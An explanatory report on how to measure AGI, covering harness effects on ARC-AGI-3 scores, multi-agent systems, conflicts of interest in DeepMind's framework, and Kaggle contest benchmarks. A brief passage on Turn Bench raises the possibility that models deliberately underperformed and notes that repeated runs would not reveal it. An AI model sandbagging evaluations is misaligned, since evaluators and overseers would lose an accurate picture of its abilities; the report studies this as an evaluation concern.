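The right comparison group depends on the purpose, so evidence alone can't determine it. A company deciding whether a system could help its engineers needs a different comparison from a government asking how AI compares with the whole population. A single large study could show how much the choice matters. If it recorded each participant's age, country, education and practice, researchers could calculate a system's percentile against any of these groups.

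## What should be tested: the model or the whole system?

Researchers also have to decide what counts as the AI system being tested. A language model on its own takes in text or images and produces a reply. Most people use one inside a product, where it may also follow the developer's instructions, search the internet, run programs, save notes and use other models. During a test, the harness (the software around the model) determines which of these things it can do, so the same model can get very different scores in different harnesses.

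### DeepMind's case for the whole system

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the system as a whole, including any built-in tools. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work, and the model may be hard to separate from the other components. Even if researchers could isolate the model, its score would be a poor guide to how the finished product performs. Burnell and colleagues add that the human brain also has distinct, interconnected modules.

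They admit that this approach makes the intelligence they attribute to a model depend on its harness, which they compare to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a memory test asks about historical events and the system can search the internet, the result shows how well the system searches.

Burnell and colleagues want researchers to settle such problems test by test. Their rule that people and AI systems must have the same tools makes the comparison fair, but a memory test in which both can search the internet would still measure searching instead of memory. Researchers who want to measure memory have to turn the search tool off, even though customers will use the system with it on.

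### What a model keeps between moves

ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's set of unfamiliar games, provides the clearest evidence of how much a harness can matter. The harness sends the model a new grid after every move and controls what the model can see of earlier turns. In March 2026 the foundation said it used no harness for its official scores. The model had no tools, and a short prompt told it that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn. But carrying over only the reply was itself a choice about memory, because a reasoning model does much of its thinking before it writes the reply.

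OpenAI examined the effects of that choice in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. The official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them. When the history grew beyond 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest messages. A model might work out, for example, that a blue block can pass through yellow cells but not grey ones. If its reply contained only the move "left", it would have to work this out again on the next turn.

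OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One retained the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised a long history instead of deleting the oldest part. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games. It reports only the combined effect of the two settings, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

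In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on the private games it uses for commercial models. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and uses compaction in long games.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
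| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |

The two scores that most reports quoted, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At maximum effort the gap is 36 percentage points, and at high effort it is 45. More effort helped a great deal in the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. This fits OpenAI's explanation, since extra thinking should help most when a model has to work out the game afresh on every move. (Scores of 98% also leave little room for improvement.)

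The scoring method enlarges the gap because it squares efficiency. A model that completed every level but took 26% more actions than the human baseline would score only about 63%. Astra's lower score could reflect slight inefficiency in many games, a smaller number of failures, or both. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. That figure must describe its play with the Provider Adapter, because a player that efficient would have scored higher than 62.7%.

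The difference remained in December. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the Standard harness but 100% with a provider adapter, according to Faisal. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) had reported in November that it was the first model to do so. In the Standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra trails Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 81.2%, by 11 points. Comparing Claude Fable 5.2's Standard score with GPT-6.2 Astra's adapter score would make OpenAI's model appear well ahead.

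### Two readings of the gap

The title of an article by Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, sums up the sceptical view that the higher score came from something engineers supplied. The foundation similarly argued in March, in *ARC-AGI-3*, that future AGI systems would not need outside help designed for a particular task.

On the opposite reading, the lower score understates what the system can do. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the human testers and the AI systems received identical information. But the people could also remember their thoughts from one move to the next without having to write them down. Someone who forgot every plan after each move would also play badly, and few would call that a fair test of their intelligence. OpenAI also trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so the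 Standard harness tests them in unfamiliar conditions.

For the Provider Adapter, the comparison with people is the better argument. Engineers supplied a way to store and summarise reasoning, but the reasoning about each game came from the model. The 99.9% score therefore fairly measures how well the whole system learns these games.

The Standard score is still useful because it shows whether a model can write notes good enough to work from, a skill people also need when they hand over a job to a colleague. Fable 5.2's 81.2% shows that a model relying on notes can score much higher than either version of Astra did with theirs.

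Neither harness isolates the model. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a commercial model may be using its own tools behind its API. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) complains that scientists know little about how the system works. This supports DeepMind's point that testing the model alone is becoming impractical.

The boundary between model and harness also changes over time. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, was first applied to GPT-3 by outside researchers. OpenAI later built the idea into its o1 model. The foundation expects other general techniques to be built into models in the same way. If they are, a model may be able to reach a score on its own that required a special harness a year earlier.

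### Perfect scores on the public games

Several teams have reached 99% or 100% on the 25 public games with harnesses that supply much more than the Provider Adapter does. A forum post by westurner quotes the developers of one harness, Schema, as reporting 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. NVIDIA completed all 183 levels and scored 100% with Claude Opus 5 in a harness called AVO. AVO has a lasting memory and a supervisor that redirects the main agent when it gets stuck.

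These results are not comparable with Astra's 99.9%. Anyone can study the public games, and the private ones are harder and deliberately different. In the official setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones. The foundation never puts public-game scores on its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a harness that completes every public game by replaying people's moves.

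NVIDIA's result also doesn't show how much AVO added. ARC Prize had scored Opus 5 at about 30%, but with a different effort setting and setup, and NVIDIA warns against treating the gap between 30% and 100% as AVO's contribution. A closer comparison is with VISTA, another harness that completed the same 183 levels with Opus 5. AVO took 6,624 actions, about 12% fewer than VISTA's 7,542, but the two harnesses differ in so many ways that the cause is unclear.

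Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a simpler design. Its harness records every move in a log file. The log serves as an external memory, since the model can search it for an early move instead of keeping the whole game in its context window. The model can also write its own programs, and Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts across the 25 games.

Access to memory and programming tools does not guarantee a high score. ARC Prize entered a general agent called OpenClaw, which had both, on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers report their own results. It scored 5.2% in May. Later entries may have used stronger models, so the difference between their scores and OpenClaw's may not come from the harness alone.

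### Which harnesses contain help for the games?

A harness can give a model general abilities, a strategy suited to this kind of game, or the answers. The table lists some examples, ordered from the least help to the most.

| Harness | What it supplies | Help specific to the games |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The model's own notes | None |
| Provider Adapter | The model's own reasoning, summarised if long | None |
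| AVO | Lasting memory and a supervisor | An interface adapted to the games |
| Strands | A log, file tools and programming tools | Software that records the games and runs the moves |
| baseline1 | A method for writing and checking a program that imitates the game | A strategy that suits games with fixed rules |
| ARC-AGI-Arcade | Manuals written by another model | Instructions from a model that has already won |
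| Human replay | People's recorded moves | The complete solution |

The manuals are the clearest case of help from another AI system. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 won all the public games and that Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42% using GPT-5.6's manuals. This shows that one model can teach another, which could be valuable at work, but the score is poor evidence that Gemini 3.7 Flash could have worked out the games itself.

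The entries in the middle of the table are harder to judge. NVIDIA first used AVO to speed up programs for its chips, and it kept the same underlying agent for the games. That is good evidence that the agent is general, but NVIDIA borrowed parts of the game interface from VISTA, which other researchers had designed for ARC-AGI-3. Strands Agents describe Schema as a specialised harness and their own as an ordinary product for developers, but someone still had to write the software that connects their harness to the games. Writing a program that imitates the world, as baseline1 does, is sensible for any system with fixed rules, but less so for a task like calming an angry customer.

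Testing a harness on tasks its designers have not seen can show how much task-specific help it contains. The foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then tested these on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation concluded that specially engineered harnesses don't carry over to new games. Astra's results support a narrower conclusion, because retaining a model's own reasoning worked very well on private games.

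A harness can also let the model build its own aids. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes one that starts without prior memory or hand-made tools. The model stores memories, writes reusable skills and revises its own instructions as it plays. This system scored 20.5% on the community leaderboard, far below the best entry, but more of its score came from what it worked out during the test.

### External memory in the other measures

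Consider an assistant that saves notes after each conversation and reads them before the next. Whether its memory is good depends on the measure.

Under DeepMind's framework, an assistant should get credit for what it remembers using notes if the notes are built into the product, since Burnell and colleagues disregard how a system remembers. By their rule, the people it is compared with should then be allowed notes too. This could lower the assistant's percentile even if the assistant hasn't changed, because people remember far more with notes.

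On the AGI Score, the same assistant might earn nothing or several points for long-term memory storage, depending on whether the examiner counts its notes as an external tool.

Chollet's formula suggests drawing the line by who wrote the notes instead. Notes that the system makes during a test record what it has learned from experience. A manual that engineers load beforehand counts as prior knowledge, and the more it contains, the less credit the system gets for its skill. This is probably the most useful distinction for ARC-AGI-3, because it separates the Provider Adapter from the manuals without having to define where the model ends.

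Under a work-based definition, it doesn't matter where the notes are kept or who wrote them, as long as the system does the job. GDPval tests this kind of memory very little, because each task comes with the information needed to do it. The Remote Labor Index consists of separate projects, so it rewards keeping track of one long project more than remembering last month's client. In 2026 its makers added tools and a second agent, which also count as changes to the harness.

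### AGI as many agents

If a system may include other models, it may include hundreds of them. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) argue that AGI may arrive through societies of agents whose combined abilities exceed those of any one model. They point out that major transitions in the history of life, such as the evolution of many-celled organisms, were highly social.

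According to *Agent networks* (Neely, 2026), the essay describes an agent as a temporary assembly of models, memories and tools, and locates the network's intelligence in the rules and procedures that connect them. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), which shares two authors with the essay, had made a similar case in March, rejecting the old idea of a single, enormously powerful machine mind.

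The argument also appears in other work from DeepMind. In a talk, *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment*, Bullard (2025) described a way to study how AI systems with different skills could form groups for tasks that none could do alone. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* that tests of single AI systems miss the effects of coordination on markets, wages and organisations. Legg also co-wrote the March framework, which compares a system with individual people.

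ARC-AGI-3 offers only limited support for the idea. Its results show that the software around a model can matter as much as the model, but Astra's near-perfect score came from letting a model keep its own reasoning, not from a society of agents. Adding agents also didn't reliably help on the public games. DreamTeam, which coordinates six agents, scored 38.1% for $18,000 in May, while Retrodict, a general agent that checks its guesses against past moves, scored 99.9% for $654 in July. Retrodict's later date may explain some of the difference. The games may also be too small to need a team, unlike a task such as running a hospital.

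Testing faculties separately could overstate what a group of agents can do together. For example, five agents might each score at the 99th percentile in a different two of DeepMind's ten faculties and at the 30th in the other eight. If a program sent each test to the right specialist, the system would score at the 99th percentile in all ten. But a negotiator has to remember earlier offers, plan the next one and notice the other side's reaction at the same time. Tests that isolate one faculty would not show whether the specialists could combine their abilities to do this. Tests of problem solving and social cognition, DeepMind's two composite faculties, would be more informative.

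Testers would also need a different human baseline. A thousand agents can outperform one person for the same reason that a company can, so the natural comparison is with a team of people who have similar time and resources. Testers would need to fix the group's membership before the test, too. Neely notes that a regulator cannot inspect a group that keeps re-forming itself, and for the same reason nobody could repeat a test of one.

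Without a fixed boundary, people can also easily credit one system with another's achievements. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives the example of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model generated the proposed proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it. The paper points out that abilities shown by several systems do not all belong to Astra. They could belong to a combined system, but only if someone ran and tested the models together.

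### A rule for reporting results

OpenAI recommends comparing models with the settings its own products use, which shows what customers will get. The foundation designed its official setup to treat every model alike, which makes it easier to compare companies. Testers can do both, as ARC Prize did with Astra. A workable rule would be to run each model on the same private tasks at the same effort setting, both in a common harness and in its developer's normal product settings, and always to publish the two scores together.

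Under this rule, Astra's result at maximum effort would be 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter, both on private games. OpenAI's announcement instead highlighted the 99.9%, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes.

Each pair of scores should come with a short description of the test:

- the exact version of the model, and of any other models it can call on
- what the harness retains between steps and between sessions
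- which tools the system can use, including internet search
- any instructions, examples or strategies written by someone who knew the tasks
- the cost, the time taken and the number of attempts
- the tools and notes available to the people in the human baseline

Developers should also finalise the harness before they see the tasks, and testers should run it unchanged on several different tests. If it improves results on only one, it probably contains help specific to that test. To measure what a harness such as AVO adds, researchers would need to run at least two models with and without it, on the same games and at the same effort. If AVO helped both models by a similar amount, most of the gain would come from AVO. If it helped only one, the gain would depend on how well that model used it, and a single score for either the model or the harness would be misleading.

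## How the DeepMind proposal was received and what followed

DeepMind's paper drew little detailed comment from other researchers. It criticised the measures of Chollet and of Hendrycks and colleagues, but neither appears to have published a reply. There also seems to be no detailed response from Gary Marcus, from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who often writes about how to test AI, or from specialists in psychometrics. Their most likely objection, that human tests may not measure the same abilities in machines, is older than the paper. Most of the reaction came from people who entered the public contest, helped to run it or wrote about it.

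### Early reactions

*DeepMind Crowdsources the Definition of AGI*, an unsigned news digest, welcomed the proposal. It complained that AI companies had for years used "AGI" as a marketing term to justify spending on computing and staff, and that without a shared standard the term could mean whatever a speaker needed. It expected DeepMind's framework to create a public baseline that rival companies would have to address. So far they have little to address, because the framework lists faculties without scores that would compare companies' systems.

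zxsimon, who won a prize in the contest, had more doubts. To zxsimon, cognitive abilities are skills of the mind, and it is debatable whether a language model has one. Models and people may behave alike when seen from outside, but the likeness disappears on looking at how each of them works. Still, zxsimon accepts that models do things people would call cognitive if a person did them.

A more practical doubt is whether a benchmark score shows a model's full ability. zxsimon suggests treating the score as ability multiplied by how well the test brings that ability out. If a model could win 90% of games but a clumsy prompt brought out only two-thirds of its ability, it would win 60%, the same as a weaker model performing at its full level. zxsimon also wonders whether some models chose bad moves deliberately, perhaps as a side effect of training them to please users. DeepMind's protocol counts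 poor prompts as a source of uncertainty, but a margin of error from repeated runs would not reveal a model that deliberately underperformed in every run.

### The conflict of interest

DeepMind is trying to build AGI, so it has a stake in how people measure it. The digest called this an obvious conflict of interest.

The conflict could affect results without anyone cheating. Suppose a company's model understands video well but plans badly. If its researchers write many video tasks for perception and only a few easy ones for planning, the model's profile will look better than it should. The company could also delay publishing a profile until one of its models did well. The direction of the bias is hard to predict, because a company that wants investment may gain if AGI seems close, while one that wants to avoid regulation may gain if it seems far away.

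As a safeguard, Burnell and colleagues call for a third party to audit the tasks and results so that other researchers can trust the findings. An auditor could check that the answer key is right, that people and AI systems worked under the same conditions, and that nobody trained a model on the questions. The last check is especially important because the tests are supposed to be private. If DeepMind wrote them, it would hold the questions and some of the models being tested, and outsiders could not inspect either.

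Technical measures may help build trust in tests of proprietary models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments for this purpose. In principle, an examiner can use such an environment to test a model without showing the questions to its developer.

However, such an audit would not test DeepMind's most important choices. An auditor could confirm that a system was at the 80th percentile in all ten faculties, but not that these were the right ten. It would also matter who chose and paid the auditor, and DeepMind does not appear to have named one.

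According to the digest, the public contest would help because independent developers would write the tests. This is partly right, since outsiders can think of tasks that DeepMind would have missed or preferred to avoid. But DeepMind had already chosen the faculties, and it ran the contest with Kaggle, a data-science platform that Google also owns.

### Auditing a definition

Aguilera Briones proposes a systematic way to examine such conflicts. The audit has five questions:

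- Who wrote the definition?
- Who stands to gain from a verdict that AGI has or hasn't arrived?
- Who decides whether a system meets the definition?
- Can outsiders verify that decision or appeal against it?
- Who may change the definition, and what must they disclose when they do?

The answers matter because a verdict can raise a company's value, trigger or delay regulation, and change what governments spend on research. Aguilera Briones accepts that an author with a stake in the verdict may still be right, but compares the problem to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. Such a standard may be technically sound, but people have reason to want someone else to check it.

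Researchers at DeepMind wrote the framework, and Google sells models that the tests would compare with those of its competitors. The framework sets no threshold for AGI, so nobody decides whether a system qualifies. This removes one opportunity for bias, but it also lets anyone claim that a system's profile shows it is or is not an AGI. Burnell and colleagues provide for outside verification and call their list of cognitive abilities a starting point, but they do not say who will do the verification or who may revise the list.

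Some of the same questions apply to rival measures. The ARC Prize Foundation writes and runs its own tests and decides when to replace them, although it doesn't sell the models it ranks. Anyone can calculate an AGI Score, so no single organization controls the result.

Aguilera Briones also rates definitions as low, partial or high on five criteria, but gives no total, because it would hide the disagreements. The table gives the ratings for two families of definitions. Performance definitions say that an AGI does as well as people on "most" or "any" cognitive tasks. The ratings for economic definitions are based on the one in OpenAI's charter.

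| Criterion | Performance | Economic |
|---|---|---|
| Can experts turn it into a test whose result they would agree on? | Partial | Partial |
| Does it require a broad range of abilities, fixed in advance? | Low | Partial |
| Does it say whether a system must set its own goals? | Low | Partial |
| Does it say which people or standard a system must match? | Low | Partial |
| Does the rule keep the same meaning over time? | Unstable | Partial |

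Performance definitions do badly mainly because the person making a claim can choose the tasks and the people the model is compared with. A company could compare its model with average adults on essay writing and leave out everything the model does poorly.

To show the effect, Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under a performance definition. It failed under capability levels such as DeepMind's 2023 scheme, psychometric definitions such as the AGI Score, and Chollet's definition by skill acquisition. The economic definition left it undecided. A sixth position, which Aguilera Briones calls deflationary, rejects yes-or-no verdicts.

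This exercise used evidence from 2024 and 2025, so it covers neither the March 2026 framework nor the much stronger models released since. Aguilera Briones also chose and rated the definitions alone, and says others need to repeat the ratings before anyone can rely on them. DeepMind's framework would probably rate well on breadth, because it fixes ten faculties in advance, and on the standard of comparison, because it specifies a sample of people. It would rate less well on the first criterion until the tests exist.

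### The Kaggle contest

DeepMind hoped the contest would supply some of those tests. Burnell and colleagues invited entries for the five faculties where they saw the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April 2026 to build a test and run it on a selection of leading models. The prizes totalled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in each faculty and $25,000 for each of the best four overall. DeepMind planned to announce the results on 1 June.

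Nicholas Kang, who manages Kaggle's benchmarks, explained the reason for asking the public. In *Agentic Evaluations at Scale* (Kang and Aaron, 2026), a talk with a colleague, he described a wastewater engineer in Turkey with 20 years' experience who knew of fatal accidents at treatment plants. The engineer built a benchmark to find out whether AI could help prevent them. An AI company would be unlikely to write such a test, because it lacks the knowledge and has little commercial reason to acquire it. Kang also said that judging an entry's originality still takes human experts, and that getting them to agree is hard.

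One of the fourteen prizes went to zxsimon and a partner for Turn Bench, a test of executive functions. Half of it consists of farming games whose goal changes partway through, and the rest is simple battles modelled on Pokémon, with three creatures on each side. Some creatures have an advantage over others, and the player has to discover which by trying them. In some battles, these advantages reverse halfway through.

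In one such battle, the model Qwen3-30B found a winning match-up on its third turn, but it went back to trying its other creatures and found again that they were worse. It settled on a plan around turn 13, when the advantages reversed, and kept to it even though it no longer worked. zxsimon attributes this to weak working memory and inflexibility. Five people who tried the games found them trivial, which suggests a gap between people and some models, but five people are far too few to work out a model's percentile.

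Turn Bench also shows how expensive such tests can be. It has eight kinds of game with 100 scenarios each, so at 20 turns per game, one model makes about 16,000 decisions. Models often wrote paragraphs of reasoning before each one. To save money, zxsimon stopped a game once the model could no longer win. In the farming games, zxsimon also counted a win as soon as the model switched to the right strategy after the goal changed. The farming scores therefore measure whether a model changes its plan, not whether it carries out the new one, although zxsimon found that models that switched correctly almost always went on to win.

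zxsimon is frank about the limits of the test. A good evaluation, in zxsimon's view, should either closely resemble the job a model will do or give stable results when the prompt and setting change. Turn Bench does neither.

According to the website nocode.tech, Eros GenAI won one of the $25,000 prizes for GAUGE, which tests whether models recognise their own uncertainty.

Other entrants published results without reporting a prize. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* describes a planning test in which a model assigns employees to shifts. Ordinary scheduling software can calculate the best answer, so the test can give a model partial credit on a scale from 0 to 100. The problems range from 105 to 3,360 shift assignments.

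| Model | Small problems | Medium problems | Large problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 | 84.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 | 71.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 | 63.1 |
| All models tested | 81.5 | 58.3 | 28.6 | |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest average of these four models but came second on the large problems, which a single planning score would not show. The large problems may also test something besides planning, since a model has to keep track of thousands of assignments and write them all out without error. A person working by hand would probably do badly too, so a score of 54 could be well above the human median, but confirming that would require results from people.

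*Prajna-Bench* (2026), an entry on metacognition, raises the same difficulty. It gives results for seven models on 100 questions, each asked in three separate runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 0.58, and Gemma 3 27B lowest, at 0.30. The differences between models were larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.0022). But a top score of 0.58 could mean either that all seven models are poor at judging their own knowledge or that the questions are hard for anyone.

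DeepMind would have to adapt entries like these before using them. Kang said the contest was meant to produce open results that others could build on, whereas the framework calls for private tests. Anyone can play the Turn Bench games online, so a developer could train a model on them. The scheduling test is easier to protect because a program can generate new problems, but a model could still learn a general method for solving them. DeepMind could keep the best ideas, write new private versions and test a large sample of people on them.

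### What DeepMind has published since

Burnell and colleagues wrote in March that they were working with academics to build private tests. As of early December 2026, DeepMind appears to have published no human baselines for the ten faculties and no cognitive profile of any real system. In August, the company's *Evals* web page listed tests of factual accuracy, web research, robot safety, chess and finding details in long texts. Some of these relate to memory or reasoning, but none shows where a system falls within a range of human scores.

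DeepMind's closest later work to the March framework is *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of whether models answer easy questions reliably. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) released it on 24 November. Oran Kelly, Ryan Burnell and Orhan Firat worked on both. The exam has 544 questions in families of four similar ones. A typical question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising.

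Most benchmarks give a model credit for a single right answer, but this exam also measures whether it succeeds on every repeated attempt and every variation. A model that gets each question right 97% of the time will get four in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴), if its errors are independent. The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of single questions correctly but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. One model scored only 18.6%. Mistakes in understanding images caused 73% of the wrong answers.

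The exam meets several of the framework's requirements. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that its questions are easy for people, many are hard for AI, and 432 of the 544 are private. The exam also measures chance variation in a system's answers, which Burnell and colleagues had listed as a source of uncertainty. But its main results are pass rates rather than human percentiles, and its 20 categories don't match the framework's ten faculties. Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly for "shock value", meaning that a leading model's failure would be surprising. Such questions help find weaknesses, but they are not a representative sample of perception or any other faculty.

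*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%. DeepMind was therefore willing to publish a test that a competitor's model won, which counts against the suspicion that its conflict of interest leads it to design tests only to make its own models look good. This is weaker evidence about the AGI framework, where more would depend on the result.

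DeepMind sought the public's help through a second Kaggle contest, open until 15 December, which offers $50,000 worth of Kaggle merchandise for everyday questions that leading models still get wrong. Rojas reports that winning entries should help shape future versions of the exam.

### Use by other researchers

At least one later paper, *Gubernaut* (Sharma, 2026), adopts parts of the framework. It describes a controller that keeps a chatbot's replies calm when a user insults or flatters it. A small model estimates how intense and how hostile each message is. The controller combines these estimates with a measure of repetition, then instructs the chatbot how to respond, for example by ignoring the hostility and addressing the evidence.

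Sharma tested four chatbots with and without the controller and had four models judge every conversation. The judges found the chatbots calmer with the controller in 15 of the 16 chatbot-judge pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in 13. Citing Burnell and colleagues, Sharma kept the wording of the test messages private so that developers could not train on them. Sharma also states which of the ten faculties the controller affects, which the tests measured and which depend on the underlying chatbot.

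Sharma used DeepMind's vocabulary and its rule about private tests, but not its full method. Sharma compared chatbots with and without the controller instead of comparing them with people. The paper also studies how a chatbot tends to behave under pressure, which Burnell and colleagues class as a propensity and leave outside the ten faculties.

### DeepMind's claim that AGI is near

In September 2026 DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. Legg, who co-wrote the March framework, is one of its three directors. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the launch essay uses AGI to mean a system with every mental ability that people have. Today's systems still fail at some basic tasks, according to the essay, but "we expect those gaps to be closed soon." The institute's front page likewise includes the phrase "as we near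 AGI", but also a notice that its essays do not represent Google's official view. Legg told the *Financial Times* that it was premature to say AGI had arrived.

The institute's definition closely resembles the framework's idea of AGI. Legg's caution also fits the framework, under which a system that lacks even one important human ability would not qualify as AGI. But there appear to be no published results from the framework to support the prediction that the gaps will soon close. DeepMind may have unpublished results, or its directors may be judging from the general pace of progress.

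The framework could make the prediction testable, but DeepMind would have to publish a profile showing which faculties were below the human median and by how much, then repeat the same private tests on later models. If metacognition, for example, rose from the 20th percentile to the 45th in a year, readers could see the gap closing and judge whether "soon" was reasonable.
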